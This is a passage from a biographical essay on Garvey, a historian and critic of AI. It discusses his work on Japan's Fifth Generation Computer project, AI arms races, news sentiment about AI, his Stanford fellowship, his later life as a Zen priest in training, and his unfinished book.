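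Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, support Garvey on the project's purpose, writing that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and that its main aim was basic research for the international community. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, a research project at the University of Tokyo, calls the FGCS an effort to overtake the American computer industry, but also thinks that visiting Americans did not recognise how far its aims differed from their own. One major goal, according to Garvey, was to make computers easier to use in Japanese, which posed little threat to anyone.

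Still, "free from corporate profit motives" is too strong. McCarthy reported that the project had borrowed about 40 young engineers and computer scientists from Japan's leading computer companies for three years at a time, and those companies presumably hoped to profit from what their employees learned. He also thought Japan wanted to stop depending on imported science so that it could keep growing. A government can publish basic research openly and still expect its own economy to benefit. The project's lack of planned products supports Garvey's case better than anyone's motives do.

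The project was also smaller than Garvey's figure of $500 million, which comes from a Japanese planning report of 1981. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The difference may be much larger in yen. Ishikawa converted at ¥130 to the dollar, but in 1981 a dollar bought about ¥220, so $500 million was then worth about ¥110 billion. If that was the planned budget, Japan spent about half of it. The project's smaller size makes the Western reaction look even more out of proportion, which supports Garvey's argument.

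Garvey complains that nobody judged the Western programmes by the standard applied to Japan's. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money". But he found the remark in Roland and Shiman, who did hold the programme to account, concluding that it "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised". War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, likewise describes a programme that over-promised, under-delivered and faded into "embarrassed obscurity".

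Roland and Shiman also found successes in Strategic Computing. The programme advanced parallel computing, and one of its expert systems planned logistics for the 1991 Gulf War so well that it reportedly saved more than the whole programme had cost. Americans could therefore call the programme a mixed result by counting its by-products, and Garvey is right that the FGCS should be judged the same way.

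The American history is harder to fit with his larger conclusion that AI is a product of contingent choices, not deterministic technological forces. Strategic Computing aimed to expand expert systems from 2,000 rules to 30,000, and to speed them up from 50 to 100 rules a second to 12,000. The faster computers arrived, but the expert systems did not improve with them. People had to write the rules by hand (the medical system MYCIN had taken twenty person-years to reach 475), and nobody worked out how to organise very large sets. Branwen reads Roland and Shiman as weak determinists, who think an agency can speed up a technology that is nearly ready but cannot make one work before its time.

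Choices explain who got funding and why so much of it went to expert systems, but not why hand-coded knowledge disappointed people in both Japan and America, which had quite different institutions.

### A second race, with China

At the end of the 2018 essay, Garvey saw another arms race forming, between America and China, and thought that this time the threat "may have some substance behind it". He cited a Chinese plan that he said explicitly aimed at "world domination in AI by 2030". The plan sets a milder goal, for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by that year. Garvey had criticised Feigenbaum and McCorduck for a similar reading of the FGCS, though the Chinese plan, unlike the FGCS, included military uses.

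Two years later, Garvey (2020) used the Japanese case as a warning. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, recounted the FGCS and the world's response to it, and drew policy lessons for the race with China. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told Stanford HAI that big technology companies were convincing officials to spend more on military AI. The American government was funding "AI with American values", and he asked whether those values included democracy. If the phrase meant only the values of the market, he said, China now had those too. He would have preferred American companies to build on democracy as their country's real distinction.

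Garvey seems to conclude from the 1980s that people can cite a rival's project to justify spending that has little to do with what the rival is doing. This is a good reason to check claims about China, but it does not show that they are false. Japan was an American ally running a civilian project, so someone could accept everything Garvey writes about the FGCS and still think that China's military use of AI requires a response.

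### Mortimer Taube and the boom of 2026

Garvey's 2021 article in the IEEE Annals of the History of Computing is about Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of information science and a critic of AI whom the field forgot. Taube published *Computers and Common Sense* in 1961. In Garvey's account, Taube's main target was the General Problem Solver, a program by Simon, Newell and their colleague Cliff Shaw that compared its present position with its goal and looked for a step to reduce the difference. This worked on well-defined puzzles, but Taube thought the name greatly exaggerated what the program could do. He argued that AI researchers had made "thinking machines" seem real largely by citing one another. Garvey admired him as an expert in information processing who criticised AI for the sake of the public, and concluded that much of his criticism still applied.

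Taube also thought AI lacked a test like the experiments that separate good physics from bad, so only outside critics could judge whether it deserved public money. AI now has such a test in mathematics, where a program can check its proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and by 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems.

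Simon and Newell's prediction about theorems had arguably come true much earlier, though still decades late. In 1996 a program by the computer scientist William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Their chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a year after losing to him 4–2.

In Garvey's pattern, a bust comes when the machines fail to do what their makers promised. By that reasoning, the third boom should be safer than the first two, at least where AI can already do the work. But the promises now include profits, and companies are borrowing heavily in expectation of them. The Bank of England has warned about the risks of that borrowing.

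Garvey describes two busts, one of them disputed, which are too few to predict whether those profits will come. In both, disappointment with the technology accompanied the loss of money. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote in 1986 that it was unfair to blame managers for failing to sell expert systems that did not perform as promised. Today's systems could perform as promised and still earn too little to repay the loans. Garvey thought the public forgot about AI's risks after earlier busts, but it might not do so after a crash caused by unpaid loans, which would cut budgets without discrediting the research.

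## Stanford, the return to Japan and what is known of his present role

Garvey went to Stanford in 2019, straight after his doctorate, as a postdoctoral fellow at two institutes. The Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) had opened that spring under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy. Stanford describes its purpose as improving research, teaching and policy on AI "to serve the collective needs of humanity". The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) began in 1983 with arms control as its main subject, and its researchers now also study biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The combination suited Garvey, whose framework came partly from the history of nuclear power. At CISAC he joined reading groups on nuclear matters and social science.

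He spoke at HAI in October 2019 about averting AI catastrophe, and at CISAC in April 2020 about governing AI's risks. Outside universities, he gave a talk called "Who Needs What Intelligence?" at the Supreme Court of California on 12 December 2019. On 28 February 2020 he presented "Second Time as Farce? Trans-Pacific AI Arms Races, Then and Now" at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. The title borrows Marx's remark that history happens twice, first as tragedy and then as farce, and the talk presumably compared the 1980s race with Japan to the later one with China. In May 2020 he was preparing a policy report on AI risk for an unnamed Washington think tank, but no such report appears on his CV of January 2022.

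California was already debating the use of algorithms in its courts when Garvey visited. In 2018 the state had passed a law replacing cash bail with risk assessments, which use a defendant's record to estimate whether he will flee or reoffend. The bail industry, which had money at stake, forced a referendum by paying to collect the signatures. Some civil rights groups objected that the assessments would be biased, and in November 2020 voters rejected the law. Whether or not Garvey discussed it with the court, the referendum is a rare case of the popular control he wanted, although it came about through the industry's money.

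### What he told Stanford to do

Near the end of the fellowship, Stanford HAI asked him whether people at a university like Stanford could still change the course of AI research when private companies did so much of it. He thought Stanford had enough standing to influence the industry, but left open how it would use that standing. He said the major problems of this century are "problems of distribution, not production", because there is already enough for everyone but a small part of humanity monopolises it. He therefore thought AI could be "human-centered" only if researchers worked on the problems of most people instead of those of Silicon Valley.

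He wanted HAI and others to fund research on poor people's problems, involve the public in decisions about what AI is needed and where, and pursue the public good even when it cut into private profits. He also asked for honest public education about the risks, and for policies that would slow innovation enough for social institutions to cope.

Stanford could do some of this itself, especially the funding and the teaching. Slowing innovation would require governments to act, and a university can only advise them. Garvey also told HAI's leaders to resist "the powerful incentives of global capitalism", though the institute's advisory council included Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

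His diagnosis and his first remedy are in some tension. If the problem is distribution, new research is an odd first step, because the people who monopolise existing products may also monopolise a better crop forecast or diagnostic tool. Public participation would partly address this, since poor people who help decide what gets built are more likely to get something they can use, but somebody would still have to pay for it.

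### Whether the news is to blame for public fear

Participation also requires experts to take the public's worries seriously, and Garvey thought many of them did not. In his thesis, he complained that AI scientists and entrepreneurs had long blamed those worries on ignorance and irresponsible journalism. In 2019 he named the problem "Terminator Syndrome", after the films about killer robots, in a two-page editorial for OMICS, a journal of integrative biology.

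The syndrome is a belief among experts that negative news coverage, and pictures of the Terminator in particular, cause the public's concern about AI. Experts who believe this have little reason to ask people what worries them, because they think they already know and that the worries are mistaken. Garvey hypothesized that the belief could stop public discussion of AI before it began.

Some experts do talk this way. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen's essay for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, quotes the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called AI coverage "sensationalised crap". Nielsen had heard similar complaints from technologists in private, several of them about "killer robots".

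The next year Garvey tested whether the coverage was negative. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, used a Google program to score the tone of news about AI from 1956 to 2018, and also examined the coverage qualitatively. They concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that coverage was negative. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, summarise the result more strongly, saying that most of the coverage was positive. They list the 2020 study's sources as the New York Times, the Associated Press, Reuters, CNBC, the International Herald Tribune, the International New York Times and the Internet Video Archive.

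Google's program gives each text a score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and a separate magnitude for how much emotion of either kind it contains. The magnitude helps distinguish neutral texts from mixed ones, since both can score near 0. If half of an article praises a surgical robot and the other half describes how it killed a patient, the article might score about 0, like a list of technical specifications, though few readers would find it neutral.

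The program also scores the tone of the words, which can differ from what the news means for the people in it. A hypothetical sentence such as "The company is delighted that its new system will do the work of 3,000 clerks" would probably count as positive, while "New system spots deadly tumours that doctors miss" might count as negative. Such errors may cancel out over many articles, but only if they are about equally common in both directions. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites Garvey and Maskal's study as an example of work using black-box methods, which make it hard to interpret the scores or analyse the results in more detail.

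The choice of sources is a bigger weakness. The New York Times renamed the International Herald Tribune the International New York Times in 2013, so three of the seven names belong to one newspaper and its international edition. Reuters and CNBC specialise in business news. There are no tabloids, where one would expect to find Terminator references. Most research in this area has the same gap, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* criticises it for drawing conclusions almost entirely from the quality press. Garvey and Maskal's findings therefore answer complaints about serious newspapers much better than complaints about the popular press.

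Studies of serious newspapers that used other methods mostly agree with them. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had online workers rate the attitude toward AI in 30 years of New York Times articles. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which also found mostly positive coverage. He suggests a likely reason is industry's influence on the news. When the Reuters Institute examined British coverage in 2018, nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

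Xian and colleagues' own study has a similar problem. They collected 24,827 English-language articles on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, from January 2018 to November 2023. The tone was neutral to positive overall, more positive in articles on business and less so in those on regulation and security. But about an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, so the study partly measured how companies describe themselves.

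The tone of press coverage may also have changed since Garvey and Maskal's data ended in 2018. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of headlines from around the world in which most were neutral, but negative headlines outnumbered positive ones. Garvey and Maskal's result is therefore poor evidence about the press today.

These averages don't show where public fear comes from. One photograph of a Terminator may leave a stronger impression than a hundred cheerful stories about product launches, and many people have seen the film itself. According to Xian and colleagues, Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI and about its effects on work, even though the overall tone stayed optimistic. A score also can't establish bias, because bias depends on what coverage the facts deserve, and neutral coverage is too favourable if AI is as dangerous as Garvey thinks.

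Still, people who blame the press for public fear are making a factual claim about what it publishes, and that claim looks wrong for the newspapers and period Garvey and Maskal studied. Garvey and Maskal did not measure how many experts believe the claim, or whether those who do are less willing to talk to the public, so that part of Terminator Syndrome remains a hypothesis.

### A special issue and the pandemic

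Garvey also spent part of the fellowship editing "Artificial Intelligence and its Discontents", a double issue of the journal Interdisciplinary Science Reviews dated 2021. He had used almost the same title for the sessions he organised in Philadelphia in 2017, so the issue probably grew out of them. Contributors included the sociologist Harry Collins, known for his long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves, who wrote "The science of artificial intelligence and its critics", and the Cambridge computer scientist Alan Blackwell, who wrote "Ethnographic artificial intelligence".

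The title of Garvey's 18-page introduction, "Unsavory Medicine for Technological Civilization", seems to play on Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents*, as does the title of the issue. The medicine is presumably criticism, which he defended as a public service in his article on Mortimer Taube, published the same year.

In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on digital health policy and an editorial on governing health technology for OMICS, both about COVID-19. Vural Özdemir, the journal's editor-in-chief, co-wrote both and is one of the four referees on Garvey's CV. This connection probably explains why a biology journal published a study of newspapers. In July 2020 Garvey gave a talk at the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology on the politics of using AI and other digital tools against the pandemic.

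### Japan from October 2020

Garvey moved to Japan in October 2020 to complete his training for the Zen priesthood. According to his Stanford HAI profile, which dates from the following months, he expected to finish in April 2021 and then join an unnamed start-up as Head of AI Strategy. He also planned to help connect Japanese and Western AI researchers, and to look for ways to apply the wisdom of Buddhism and democracy, which the profile calls ancient "Human-Centered" institutions, to modern technology.

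It is doubtful whether he took the job. On his CV of 5 January 2022, Garvey listed the Stanford fellowship and two Stanford affiliations as his only professional appointments. He may have left the start-up out because the CV, which includes five courses he was prepared to teach, looks intended for academic employers. But a job in AI strategy would have helped such an application, so it seems more likely that he never started or had already left. A copy of the CV is on ProZ, a marketplace for translators, so he may also have been looking for translation work. He kept up some academic work after the move. In 2021 he began reviewing papers for the journal AI & Society, and that November he was a discussant at a Society for the History of Technology session on the use of history in technology policy.

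The CV lists him as an affiliate fellow of HAI and a network affiliate of CISAC from 2020 onwards. An affiliate has a recognised connection with an institute but is not on its staff. When The Mainichi called him "a sociologist at Stanford University" in July 2021, his fellowship there had already ended. HAI's profile lists him as a network affiliate, not an affiliate fellow. The profile was still online in April 2024, but it described his plans for April 2021 as upcoming, so it is weak evidence that he was still an affiliate in 2024.

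The Mainichi article focused more on his plans for Keigakuji, a temple more than 300 years old in the mountains of Nagaoka, Niigata Prefecture. The temple had become a recognised *dojo*, or training hall, for seated meditation in March 2021. Garvey aimed to become its chief priest and hoped to use meditation to revitalise the area. Eight days after the article, a local television programme introduced him as an American priest still in training at a temple in Sanjo, the city where he had once taught.

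By January 2022 his CV listed addresses at both HAI and Keigakuji. *Shunryu Garvey*, an undated profile on the website of the reference manager Zotero, gives the temple as his only affiliation. It was online in April 2024, but he may have written it years earlier. Neither document shows whether he became chief priest. The dated record of his posts ends in January 2022, and his position in December 2026 is unknown.

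### The book and "Against AI Ethics"

For several years Garvey worked on turning his thesis into a book, and he changed its title as he went.

| Date | Title | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | *Averting A.I. Catastrophe: Improving Democratic Intelligence for Technological Risk Governance* | Finished thesis |
| May 2020 | *Terminated? How Societies Can Avert the Coming AI Catastrophe* | Garvey was adapting the thesis |
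| Between October 2020 and April 2021 | *Terminated? How Society Can Avert the Coming AI Catastrophe* | Under review |
| January 2022 | *Terminated? Strategic Governance for AI Catastrophe Aversion* | In preparation |
| Undated, online in April 2024 | None given | Zotero has him "working on a book" about governing AI |

A manuscript that goes from "under review" back to "in preparation" has usually been rejected or returned for large changes, though Garvey may have withdrawn it himself. The titles from 2020 are surprising because he told Stanford HAI that he wanted to get away from the image of a Terminator killing everyone. "The Coming AI Catastrophe" also sounds like the talk of inevitability he objected to. By 2022 he had dropped "Coming" but kept "Terminated?".

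The CV also lists four papers in preparation. Garvey intended "Against AI Ethics: A View from Political Decision Theory" for the 2022 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, and a companion piece, "AI Ethics?: A Strategic Alternative", for the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. Both probably extended his point about privacy, that asking who was missing from a decision is more useful than calling it unethical. If so, he would have needed some ethics of his own, because identifying who is missing requires first judging which people deserve a say and how much weight to give those who stand to lose most.

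A third draft, "Bounded by Rationality", was about the limits of bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option because they have too little time and information to find the best one. Simon had been a main figure in Garvey's history of AI's broken promises, and Garvey seems to have been challenging his theory of decision making too. The fourth draft was a review of two thousand years of intelligent machines for the journal Technology and Culture.
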